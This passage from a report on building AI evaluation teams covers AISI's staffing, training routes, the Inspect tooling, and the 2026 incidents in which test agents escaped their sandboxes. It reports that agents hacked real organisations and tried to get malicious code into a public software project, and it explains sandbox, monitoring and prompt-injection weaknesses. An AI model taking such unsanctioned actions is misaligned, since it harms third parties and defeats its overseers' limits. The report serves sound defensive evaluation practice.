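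### How the UK built its institute

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Taskforce reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. They came from organisations such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research.

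By 30 October the total had reached 150 years. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) nevertheless described persuading leading researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge so far. It could not match the industry's pay, and researchers also valued the prestige of the leading companies and the chance to learn there. The Taskforce instead appealed to them with its mission as the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

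The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. According to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), it had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also begun testing models before their release, about eight months after Hogarth arrived. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number of technical researchers at more than 30 that May, and the institute's website now gives a figure of more than 100. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's own count unless one of the two figures is imprecise.

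Hogarth described the researchers' total years of experience as the institute's core performance indicator. By January 2024 the total was 168, or about seven years for each of the 23 researchers. ChatGPT was little more than a year old, so the figure must include a good deal of earlier machine-learning research. It was a sensible way to show ministers that the government no longer depended on one person. But hiring a senior professor who did no evaluation work would also have raised the total, so it did not measure how good the team was at evaluation.

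Senior appointments helped further recruitment. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit doubted they would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director in February 2024, alongside Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Hogarth used the announcement to invite applications from people who wanted to work with them. A consultancy or a small ministry probably cannot repeat this, but it could offer applicants a placement with a partner whose staff they want to learn from.

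#### Pay and civil-service rules

AISI pays its technical staff much more than ordinary civil-service grades allow by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. At the highest advertised level, the base is £68,770 and the allowance brings the total to £145,000. Pension contributions apply only to the base. The allowance lets a government department pay for scarce skills without changing everyone else's salary scale, though it may cause resentment among non-technical colleagues doing equally demanding work.

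AISI still pays far less than AI companies. TIME's *Jade Leung* reported that Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to join the institute. The New York Times wrote that many at AISI had given up multimillion-dollar packages, and that some described their time there as a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that people will accept AISI's salaries for a few years but not for a career. One AISI advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, asked for recruits who could stay for at least 24 months.

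AISI had to follow the government's rules, though it calls itself a start-up in the government. The Taskforce remained part of its department, under the same Treasury spending controls and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving. But it had close support from the prime minister and people who knew how to get things approved. Ollie Ilott, its first director, came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. A newcomer that copies the informal culture and technical hiring but has nobody like Ilott may find its new engineers waiting months for computers.

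Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, described staffing obstacles there in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion structures frustrated staff. Name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, intended to make hiring fair, could make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills. AISI's response included a pilot of "Class Approvals", which allowed faster hiring while keeping interview and oversight standards. Wallich was speaking from experience and gave no figures for the time saved.

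Better recruitment cannot solve the problem of security clearance. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved to the UK could therefore test a model for months without being allowed to hear what the intelligence agencies know about the people who might misuse it. A government team may need a cleared colleague who can use secret information to choose tasks and give the others an unclassified version.

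#### Speed and departures

A new institute should be cautious about using AISI's first year as a timetable. In June 2023, before the team existed, leading companies had already promised the UK early access to their models, and the summit at Bletchley Park that November gave everyone a deadline. A useful comparison is the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another British government unit, which builds AI tools for public services and does not test frontier models. It started with 30 employees in November 2023 and had 43 by September 2024, against an agreed total of 70 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). It grew by between one and two people a month, even with political support of its own.

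Some of AISI's early leaders left quickly. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to his other work after about six months. The Taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by the following February she had agreed to collaborate in some other way. The institute's careers page now lists Irving and Gal among its former leaders. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back from her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons but continue to advise. At least three people have served as director or interim director since November 2024.

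These departures do not necessarily mean that AISI has a retention problem, since leaders of young organisations often move on and there seems to be no public figure for its staff turnover. Hogarth still chairs the institute, Summerfield is still a research director, and Nate Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, has been there since the beginning. The institute also kept testing. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports 16 models evaluated by November 2024, with suites of tests and software that would outlast the people who wrote them. An organisation with six staff would find it harder to cope with losing its research lead.

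The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The Financial Times's unnamed sources blamed tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about what the models could do. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. If so, the mission that attracts recruits despite lower pay may also make it harder for them to refuse to work another weekend. A first team should probably turn down some tests even when it could just about manage them, particularly if two would fall in the same fortnight.

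The government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money may relieve some of the pressure on AISI's staff, but it will also make AISI a stronger competitor for the people that newer organisations hope to hire.

### Working with a smaller budget

Few governments will spend as much as the UK. Canada, whose institute opened in November 2024, set aside C$50 million for it over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Even the US centre will receive only about $10 million this year, according to the New York Times.

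Canada has made up for its small size partly by using existing institutions. It funds academic research through CIFAR, a research organisation, and runs government-directed projects through the National Research Council. This resembles the model of a small core with outside experts. It avoids recruiting a large staff, but the researchers remain university employees, and their interests may not match the next evaluation a minister needs.

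In May 2024 the British and Canadian governments announced a partnership that would let their institutes share expertise and open routes for secondments. Such an agreement could be worth more to Canada's smaller institute than several additional salaries, if people actually move between the two. The announcement set no number of secondees or length of stay.

Salaries and pensions for the illustrative team of six would take up less than a fifth of Canada's average yearly budget, before computing and overheads. A small institute could therefore afford competent teams for one or two risks, but not the range of work that AISI does, from hacking and biology to the influence of chatbots on political opinions. It would have to choose risks where it can add something, such as those in languages that American and British testers do not speak, and rely on partners for the rest.

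### Courses and fellowships

Governments and firms can also train people they already employ. At AISI, Wallich and a colleague developed training on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. The training aims to give them a basic understanding of what the models can do, which would help an official commission a test or read a report. The figure of 400 measures attendance, and Wallich offered no evidence of what participants could do afterwards. Attending such a course does not make someone an evaluator, and AISI did not claim that it does.

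ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is closer to what an evaluation engineer needs. It is a full-time course in London, lasting four to five weeks, for people who already program well in Python and are comfortable with university-level mathematics. Participants build and train neural networks, study how language models work internally, and learn reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good results. One part covers evaluations, including how to write test questions and build and test an agent. The organisers publish the materials for free, so an employer can also have its engineers work through the evaluation part together in-house.

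ARENA's organisers report on outcomes largely through surveys in which participants rate their own skills and describe their plans. These surveys can show that people found the course useful and that some went on to related jobs, but not that it made them better evaluators, because selective admission favours people who might have become good evaluators without it. For an engineer from an audit firm, the main value may be learning enough to ask a good question when a run goes wrong.

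Research fellowships last longer and offer less instruction and more supervision. MATS, which began as a programme for research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months, and some fellows continue for longer. Most applicants need strong technical skills or some research experience. Fellows usually finish with a piece of research that future employers can read and judge. Not every project involves evaluation, so an organisation hiring a tester should check what the fellow worked on and who supervised it.

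MATS also tracks its alumni mainly through their own reports of their later work. A high share of alumni in AI safety jobs would be good for the field, but it would reflect careful selection and useful contacts as well as the mentoring. The Constellation Institute, where Wallich now works, has relaunched another scheme, the Astra Fellowship, partly to reduce hiring bottlenecks and make specialists easier for employers to find. A new organisation may find both schemes more useful for recruiting than for training its existing staff, few of whom can be away for three months.

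Security professionals who test company networks already know how to agree the limits of an attack, keep a log and report a weakness without helping criminals. Training companies sell conversion courses that teach them to attack AI systems, for example by prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The courses usually last days or weeks, and some end with an examination set by the provider.

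Those courses are likely to leave gaps where AI evaluation differs most from network security. A tester who finds a vulnerability in a network can normally reproduce it, but a model may reveal a dangerous instruction only once in 40 attempts, so the tester has to think about rates and sample sizes. Conversion courses also concentrate on breaking in, so their graduates may have had little practice at measuring how capable a model is or noticing when it failed because of a badly written prompt. An engineer who has done ARENA and a security tester who has taken a conversion course would make a better pair than two such engineers or two such testers.

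### Contributing to public test collections

An engineer can also learn by repeating someone else's evaluation. AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, in May 2024, and published dozens of evaluations for it that November. A beginner can choose one of these, run it on a model with a published score and try to explain any difference. A small test costs little to run, and the exercise builds some of the troubleshooting skill that comes mainly with practice.

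The next step is to write a new test, or convert an existing one, and submit it to a public collection. The work has no fixed length or formal entry requirement, but a contributor needs to program reasonably well. If the maintainers review the code, a newcomer gets comments from more experienced people without their employers needing a contract. An accepted contribution is better evidence of skill than a course certificate, because other people have been able to run it.

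A contribution is still incomplete evidence. A reviewer can check that the software scores answers correctly but may never learn how long the contributor spent trying to get the best out of a model. Nobody seems to have measured whether contributors later run better evaluations, and volunteers are probably unusually keen to begin with. This route is unsuitable for sensitive work, since a team cannot post questions about making a pathogen to get feedback.

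### Public red-teaming exercises

Public red-teaming exercises have the lowest entry requirements. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots that Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran with government partners in 2024. The pilots aimed to find harms that developers' own testers miss, perhaps because those testers are too alike or rely on the developer's categories of harm. The organisers designed the exercises to examine models, so any training participants received was a by-product.

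NIST's pilot took place online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models break their rules in as many ways as possible, in scenarios that required little specialist knowledge. In one scenario, participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. In others, they tried to get a travel assistant to invent facts or produce nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal endings.

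That October, the organisers invited some of the 30 highest-scoring red-teamers to a conference on machine learning and information security, for an exercise with a US government partner that the organisers did not name. In two teams, the participants attacked office software from four companies that had applied to have their products tested. They looked for failures in six categories of risk from NIST's guidance on generative AI, and also judged whether those categories were useful for red-teaming. The second task was perhaps closer to an evaluator's job, since it required participants to question the framework they were given.

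Late that year, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise on bias in nine countries and languages, partly online and partly in person. A model may avoid a stereotype in English but repeat it in another language, where a tester who speaks only English would not notice. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced data useful for building benchmarks and showed the Singaporean government where it needed to do more work. An institute with a small budget could gain something similar from local speakers who have never programmed.

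Kennedy and colleagues conclude that exercises of this kind produce meaningful results and could work in most countries or regions that develop AI. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. The pilots show that organisers can enrol hundreds of people, run an exercise across several countries and persuade companies to submit their products. But the paper does not report how often the attacks succeeded or measure whether participants became better at red-teaming. Several of its contributors also work for Humane Intelligence or the Singaporean authority, which organised the exercises they assess.

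The invitation to the best scorers, 30 of 457 participants or about one in 15, suggests that a new organisation could use such an exercise to find candidates who would not otherwise have applied, including people without a technical degree. The scores give direct evidence of performance, which a CV cannot. The organisation would still have to test candidates on its own subject, because skill at getting a television guide to reveal an ending may not carry over to hospital networks. To find out whether the exercise taught anything, the organisers could give participants a similar task before and after it, and give the same two tasks to people on the waiting list.

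## Tools, infrastructure and safe test environments

A new team does not have to write its own evaluation software. On 18 June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a free guide to the technical system it had spent two years building for its own tests. AISI had observed that teams attempting serious evaluation tend to build much of the same infrastructure from scratch. The guide could save a new team months of work, but following it doesn't guarantee a safe test. Five weeks after its release, agents in one of AISI's own evaluations began acting against real people and organisations.

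### The five layers

AISI calls the first layer Evaluate, and its core is the open-source tool Inspect. An Inspect test has a dataset of tasks, a solver that puts them to the model and can give it tools, and a scorer that marks the results. A team can run the same test on models from different developers and read the transcripts in the logs afterwards. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and agent tasks.

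A ready-made test can still be poor. AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the 23 November version of the collection, still carried a beta label. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a fundraising website for charitable projects, people working on the collection wrote that researchers who create benchmarks have too little incentive to spend time checking the code. They had an interest in stressing the problem, but they had also collected detailed comments from eight staff at the British and American government institutes.

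The Isolate layer provides sandboxes, which are closed computing environments where the model's commands run. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. AISI offers three free plug-ins. The Docker Compose plug-in creates containers, which are easy to start with but share the core of the host computer's operating system. The Kubernetes plug-in manages larger groups of containers to simulate more complex networks. The Proxmox plug-in runs high-risk tests in a virtual machine with its own operating system. The organisation still has to supply the computers and decide how much isolation each test needs. AISI's protocol separates decisions about the model's tools, protection of the host computer and network access, because a test can be secure in one respect but not in another.

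METR has built an open-source platform on top of Inspect, and its documentation, *Isolation Levels*, shows how easily a newcomer could give a model internet access by mistake. Sandboxes have no internet access by default. At the "standard" level, a task's own configuration file can turn access on, but at the "strict" level only the settings for the whole evaluation can do so. A team that downloads somebody else's task should therefore run it at the strict level or read its configuration file first. The sandbox's rules also do not cover web searches that the model's developer runs on its own servers, so METR advises evaluators to treat that feature as network access.

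The Connect layer sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so the organisation can control costs and record requests. The University of Birmingham's *Build It and They Will… Build It?* describes a similar gateway that gives staff and students access to several language models, with separate limits on their use. An evaluation team whose employer already has a gateway could start with that, if the gateway keeps complete records and does not block the harmful-looking prompts that some tests require.

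Run covers the researcher's working platform, including the machine, the data and the computing power. Scale is for hosting the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on something like a supercomputer. A team that tests commercial models over the internet doesn't need Scale at first. AISI links to open-source code only where it exists, and a team using free code still has to pay for cloud machines, secure storage for transcripts and an engineer to keep everything working.

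Apollo Research announced on 13 November 2024 that it would move to Inspect, although it already had its own framework. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the move. The company expected to lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks converting old tests. But it had found it painful to convert its tests into the software its partners used. During a three-month trial, Apollo built and ran tests at scale and found various problems, none of which it thought fundamental. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours.

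This is one satisfied user's account, and it does not measure the time saved. Apollo's engineers could also diagnose faults that beginners might not be able to. But a newcomer has no old tests to convert. METR also uses Inspect, so a team that learns it will be able to read and rerun much of what an experienced partner produces.

### AI agents as assistants

AI agents can now do part of the engineering. *Fit testing AI benchmarking* is a former iOS engineer's account of adding a benchmark of moral reasoning to Inspect within three weeks, as a first project with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The engineer found the work familiar, since it mostly meant building tools to a specification and checking that automated tests covered the code. The agent helped a professional programmer work in a different programming language, but it did not have to decide what the benchmark should measure,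 because another organisation had already done that.

Evaluators also use agents to search for failures. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model holds conversations with the model under test and another scores them. Anthropic used Petri to make comparisons when it assessed a new model in April 2026. In July, AISI described an exercise in which frontier models looked for misconfigurations in AISI's research platform.

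Tools probably save the most time in reading transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet when it should not have. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed about 13 years. Anthropic had identified three incidents by the end of the second day.

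There was also a fourth case. Anthropic later explained that its agents had missed a whole set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and, according to SecurityWeek, found no other case of similar or greater severity. A financial auditor would recognise this as a problem of completeness and would compare the transcripts searched with a separate list of all the runs. An audit firm with little experience of AI could do this check from its first day.

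Checking is harder when failures are rare. Irregular, a contractor that builds test environments for AI developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose a monitoring agent wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs it would raise about 100 false alarms for one real incident, and a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would nearly always be right. In Anthropic's training work, human reviewers similarly dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors about faulty training tasks.

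A team can test such a monitor by altering a few transcripts to include a clear breach and counting how many it finds. A random sample of 200 transcripts would not work, because it would probably contain no real violations. Knowing what a convincing breach looks like again takes experience.

Coding agents seem to reduce the programming a new team has to do more than the judgement it needs. Nobody appears to have compared beginners who use agents with those who do not, so the size of the saving is unknown. A team might manage with less coding experience than it would have needed two years ago, but giving up the second engineer who checks the first one's work would be risky, because an agent can produce a plausible but faulty test much faster than a person can.

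### How tests reached real systems

Several experienced organisations failed to contain their tests in 2026, for different reasons. According to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had reached the internet through an unknown flaw. Misconfigurations gave Anthropic's and Meta's models access to the live internet, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, was too permissive in listing the addresses its model could contact. A new team can do little about unknown flaws, but it can check its own settings.

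The Anthropic cases took place in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company knew. In one scenario, the invented name of the target company matched a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, which involved six of 141,006 runs, its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

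Irregular normally checks invented names against real ones, but it overlooked this little-known domain. It runs at least thousands of simulations, typically with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that security experts thought the company's account left key questions unanswered, and that Irregular had not given the total number of incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests. A shared contractor can thus spread one mistake to several clients, and a client that hires an experienced supplier still has to check its work.

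AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close and that preventing harm had depended on human vigilance.

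The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out into AISI's other systems. That part of the containment worked, but it could not limit what the agents did over an open connection. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models. It later admitted it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

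### Containing a test

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The default is to test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and an offline test may indeed underestimate what a criminal who can look things up could do. A team new to this work should still test offline and state that limitation in its report. It can put copies of the necessary tools inside the sandbox, or simulate the outside world, as AISI did in September when it studied unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

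Before the test, the team and its partners should write down the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access, and a shared document might have exposed that misunderstanding. The prompt should state the same limits. Anthropic recommends phrasing them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Instructions can also be incomplete. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

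The team should also confirm that the task has a legitimate solution. In some of AISI's runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, though some agents broke them even when they had the instructions they needed.

Someone other than the builder should then check that the sandbox is closed by trying to reach outside addresses from inside it and recording the result. A builder who believes the connection is off may test only what they remember configuring. Anthropic asks for verification before every evaluation but doesn't specify who should do it. If a contractor built the environment, the client can do the check. Irregular also recommends reviewing invented names before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

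Directly testing whether a connection out of the test environment is open takes minutes and gives an answer even if no model uses the connection. A trial in which the model stays inside the environment can't replace this check. If a model leaves in one run out of 10,000, a trial of 100 runs has only about a 1% chance of revealing the open connection.

In AISI's case, the unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July, but nobody noticed until the following Tuesday morning, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Monitoring designed for that evaluation might have caught it sooner. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools are little help, because they also flag the attacks the model is supposed to make. Monitoring is much easier in an offline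 test, because any attempt to connect to an outside address is a reason to stop.

The person who receives the alert needs authority to stop the run without first asking the research lead or the client. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. A new team should rehearse these steps, and should not leave a high-risk test running over a weekend unless someone is on duty. In the cybersecurity agency's team of six, the security engineer could have this authority, with the programme manager as deputy.

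The same two people could be the incident contacts. Anthropic found its three cases by Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. Irregular told OpenAI about its own case on 29 July. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI did not hear about it until 3 August. Some delay is understandable while investigators work out what happened, but a developer needs an early warning if its other testers may be using a similar set-up. The partners should exchange names and telephone numbers before the test and agree how to share transcripts, which may contain stolen passwords or details of an attack.

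These practices come from organisations' accounts of their own failures, and no published results yet show how well they work. Most are cheap, however, and the incidents give a specific reason for each. Time may be a bigger constraint than money. A team with 48 hours for an evaluation will be tempted to skip the checks, so it should agree a timetable that includes them or decline the work.

### An order of work for beginners

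Beginners can learn most of the routine on harmless tests. The order below is a judgement based on the tools and incidents described above, since nobody seems to have compared different sequences.

| Stage | What to test | Environment | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public question-and-answer benchmark on a model already on sale | The model answers questions and has no tools | The team can reproduce a published score or explain the difference |
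| 2 | The team's own harmless questions from its field | As above, with an automatic grader | The grader agrees well enough with people who know the subject |
| 3 | Harmless agent tasks, such as repairing a program | An offline container | A second person has checked the network, and the team has found planted violations and rehearsed a stop |
| 4 | Hacking exercises on a publicly available model with its usual safeguards | An offline virtual machine with live monitoring | An experienced evaluator has reviewed the set-up and a sample of transcripts |
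| 5 | Dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model, or one with reduced safeguards | As in stage 4, with written scope and incident contacts agreed with the developer | The experienced partner no longer has to correct important decisions |

The team should go back a stage when something important changes. A team that has tested chatbots for a year is still a beginner when it first lets a model run commands, and a sandbox that was adequate for last year's models may not be for this year's.

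For biological and chemical tests, stage 4 would need to focus instead on who may read the test material and where the team stores it. A model that only answers questions cannot attack a computer network, so the main danger is that the team's questions, or the model's correct answers, reach someone who could misuse them.

The hospital test belongs at stage 4 or 5 because it involves agents breaking into networks. If the minister needs an answer before the team has completed the first three stages, the agency should commission the test from an experienced evaluator. The agency's own engineers can still check the network from inside the sandbox and read the transcripts as they arrive.

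## What supervised practice adds to instruction

A new team can work through harmless tests on its own, but it needs an experienced evaluator to review its set-up before it moves on to hacking tests. Studies of physicists, shopkeepers, teachers and programmers suggest what contact with an experienced colleague adds beyond a detailed manual, and how long the benefit lasts.

### The laser that nobody built from the instructions

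Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study, showed how it affected physicists trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser early in 1970. It ran at ordinary air pressure, at which an electric discharge tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

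In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins mapped twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody had worked at the other laboratory for a longer period. One visit was often not enough, and physicists who failed after returning home would telephone and visit again.

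In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what a visitor would learn. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not the wire's length. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire would be too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

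Anybody could have written down the length of that wire, but the builders often did not know which details mattered. Only his earlier experience let one member of the Canadian laboratory see that another team's success depended on a property of its transformer that physicists then considered insignificant. Experts also passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A team that tried to do so found the work impossible, but another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

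Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. An organisation choosing a trainer for its first evaluation team should therefore ask which evaluations the trainer has run, because a consultant who has only studied the guidance may not be able to pass on the skill.

Secrecy may also explain some of these failures. British universities competed with one another, and some physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to repeat the work. AISI, by contrast, wants other teams to use the methods in its playbook, so its guidance may work better than the early laser articles did. A much more detailed article on the laser eventually appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an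 American team that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

Collins accepted that the laser was an unusually suitable case, because it was new and physicists had not learned to build one during their training. He later found a similar problem with an established measurement. In the 1970s and 1980s Russian physicists measured how little energy vibrating sapphire loses, and Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat the results. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, stressed the importance of personal contact and trust between the laboratories, but also suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make results easier to reproduce. Evaluators could make their reports more useful to beginners by describing the prompts and tools that failed as well as the ones behind the final score.

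### What a learner has to know already

Nearly every laboratory that Collins studied preferred to share information with people who had something to offer in return. What a new organisation already knows may therefore affect whether a partner will help it, and it also affects how much the organisation can learn from that help.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on related knowledge the firm already has. Their evidence includes a psychology study in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Other experiments suggested that people who stop practising one type of problem before mastering it can apply little of what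 they learned to the next. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that brief exposure to a subject is not enough.

An engineer from a cybersecurity agency who had never run an agent in a container might spend her placement at a partner organisation learning to use the Inspect software. If she had already completed some harmless tests, she could instead ask why the partner rejected a low score and tried another prompt, something she could not learn from the manual.

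The agency also has to decide how many people should learn from the partner. Firms often rely on a "gatekeeper", who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that the colleagues need some background to understand the gatekeeper. When a technology changes quickly and unpredictably, they recommend exposing a wider range of staff to outside knowledge, because one person may not see where that knowledge would be useful. In a team of six, the second engineer and the security engineer should probably meet the partner too.

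Cohen and Levinthal argue that hiring an expert or a consultant only partly solves the problem, because useful knowledge often concerns a firm's own needs and routines. An outside evaluator may know how to get the best performance from a model without knowing which hospital systems the minister can order managers to repair. That gap matters more when the organisation wants evaluation to become part of its regular work than when it wants only a single test result.

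Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. It has too little knowledge to recognise important developments, so it sees no reason to invest in learning about them. A regulator that outsourced all its testing could similarly lose the ability to judge the reports it was buying, without noticing. However, the theory was about commercial research, and they tested it with data on firms' research spending. They did not measure how much preparation a team needs before a partner can help it.

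### Mentors and classes in Kenya

Collins could not tell how the same laboratories would have done without their visits. Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2017), in *Mentors or Teachers?*, dealt with that problem by assigning help at random. They worked with 372 women under 40 who had run very small businesses for less than five years in Dandora, a slum in Nairobi. All received about $48 in cash. A control group of 119 received nothing else, 129 were also offered classes, and 124 were each also given a mentor.

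University staff taught the four two-hour classes, which covered marketing, accounting, managing costs and stock, and writing a business plan. Each mentor was an older woman with a profitable business in the same trade and community as the younger woman she advised. For a month, each pair met weekly at the mentor's business. Brooks and colleagues suggested some questions, such as what problems the younger woman had faced that week, but let the pairs decide what to discuss. The researchers paid each mentor less than $10.

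Over the following year, the women with mentors earned about 20% more profit on average than the control group. The classes had no detectable effect on profit. They did lead more women to keep some kind of business records (about 86%, compared with 74% of the control group), but this difference lasted only about four months. Someone who judged the classes by whether the women had adopted the methods would have considered them a success.

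The benefit of mentoring did not last either. Four months after the programme, the women with mentors earned 995 Kenyan shillings a week more than the control group, or about 60% of that group's average profit at the time. After seven months the difference was 916 shillings, and after twelve months it had disappeared.

By then only 45% of the pairs were still meeting. The women who still saw their mentors earned 55% more than those who had stopped, though the two groups had started with nearly the same profits. The pairs that continued were not chosen at random, so the women in them may have differed in other ways. But in nearly 70% of the pairs that had stopped, the younger woman said the mentor had ended the meetings, and Brooks and colleagues found no sign that recent changes in profit predicted who would continue.

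According to the paper, the mentors probably helped mainly by supplying local information that soon went out of date, particularly about where to buy stock cheaply. Even in the control group, 62% of the women changed suppliers during the study, and the figure was 19 percentage points higher among those with mentors. A woman who lost her mentor would have lost her source of information about the next good supplier.

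The trial does not isolate the effect of practice, because the classes were general and taught in groups, while the mentoring was individual and dealt with each woman's current problems. A class on the cheapest suppliers in Dandora might have raised profits too. The result still gives a new evaluation team a reason to ask a partner for help with its own test, and to keep in touch after the placement ends.

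Brooks and colleagues compared the mentors with women who had narrowly missed being selected, and found no effect of mentoring on the mentors' profits four months later. The programme therefore cost everyone involved little, but an hour of an experienced AI evaluator's time costs far more than an hour of a mentor's time in Dandora.

### Coaching teachers, and what happens at scale

Teacher coaching is closer to supervised practice. A coach typically watches a lesson, live or recorded, and then discusses it with the teacher. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined the results of 60 studies, of which 56 were randomised trials and 55 were from the United States. It counted only pupils' standardised test scores and ratings by observers who did not know which teachers had been coached, and excluded teachers' opinions of their own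 progress.

Coaching improved the quality of teaching by 0.49 standard deviations, enough to move an average teacher to about the 69th percentile. That gain is larger than the usual gap in teaching quality between novices and veterans. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 57th percentile. After Kraft and colleagues adjusted for studies that might never have been published, the estimates fell to about 0.34 for teaching and 0.14 for test scores.

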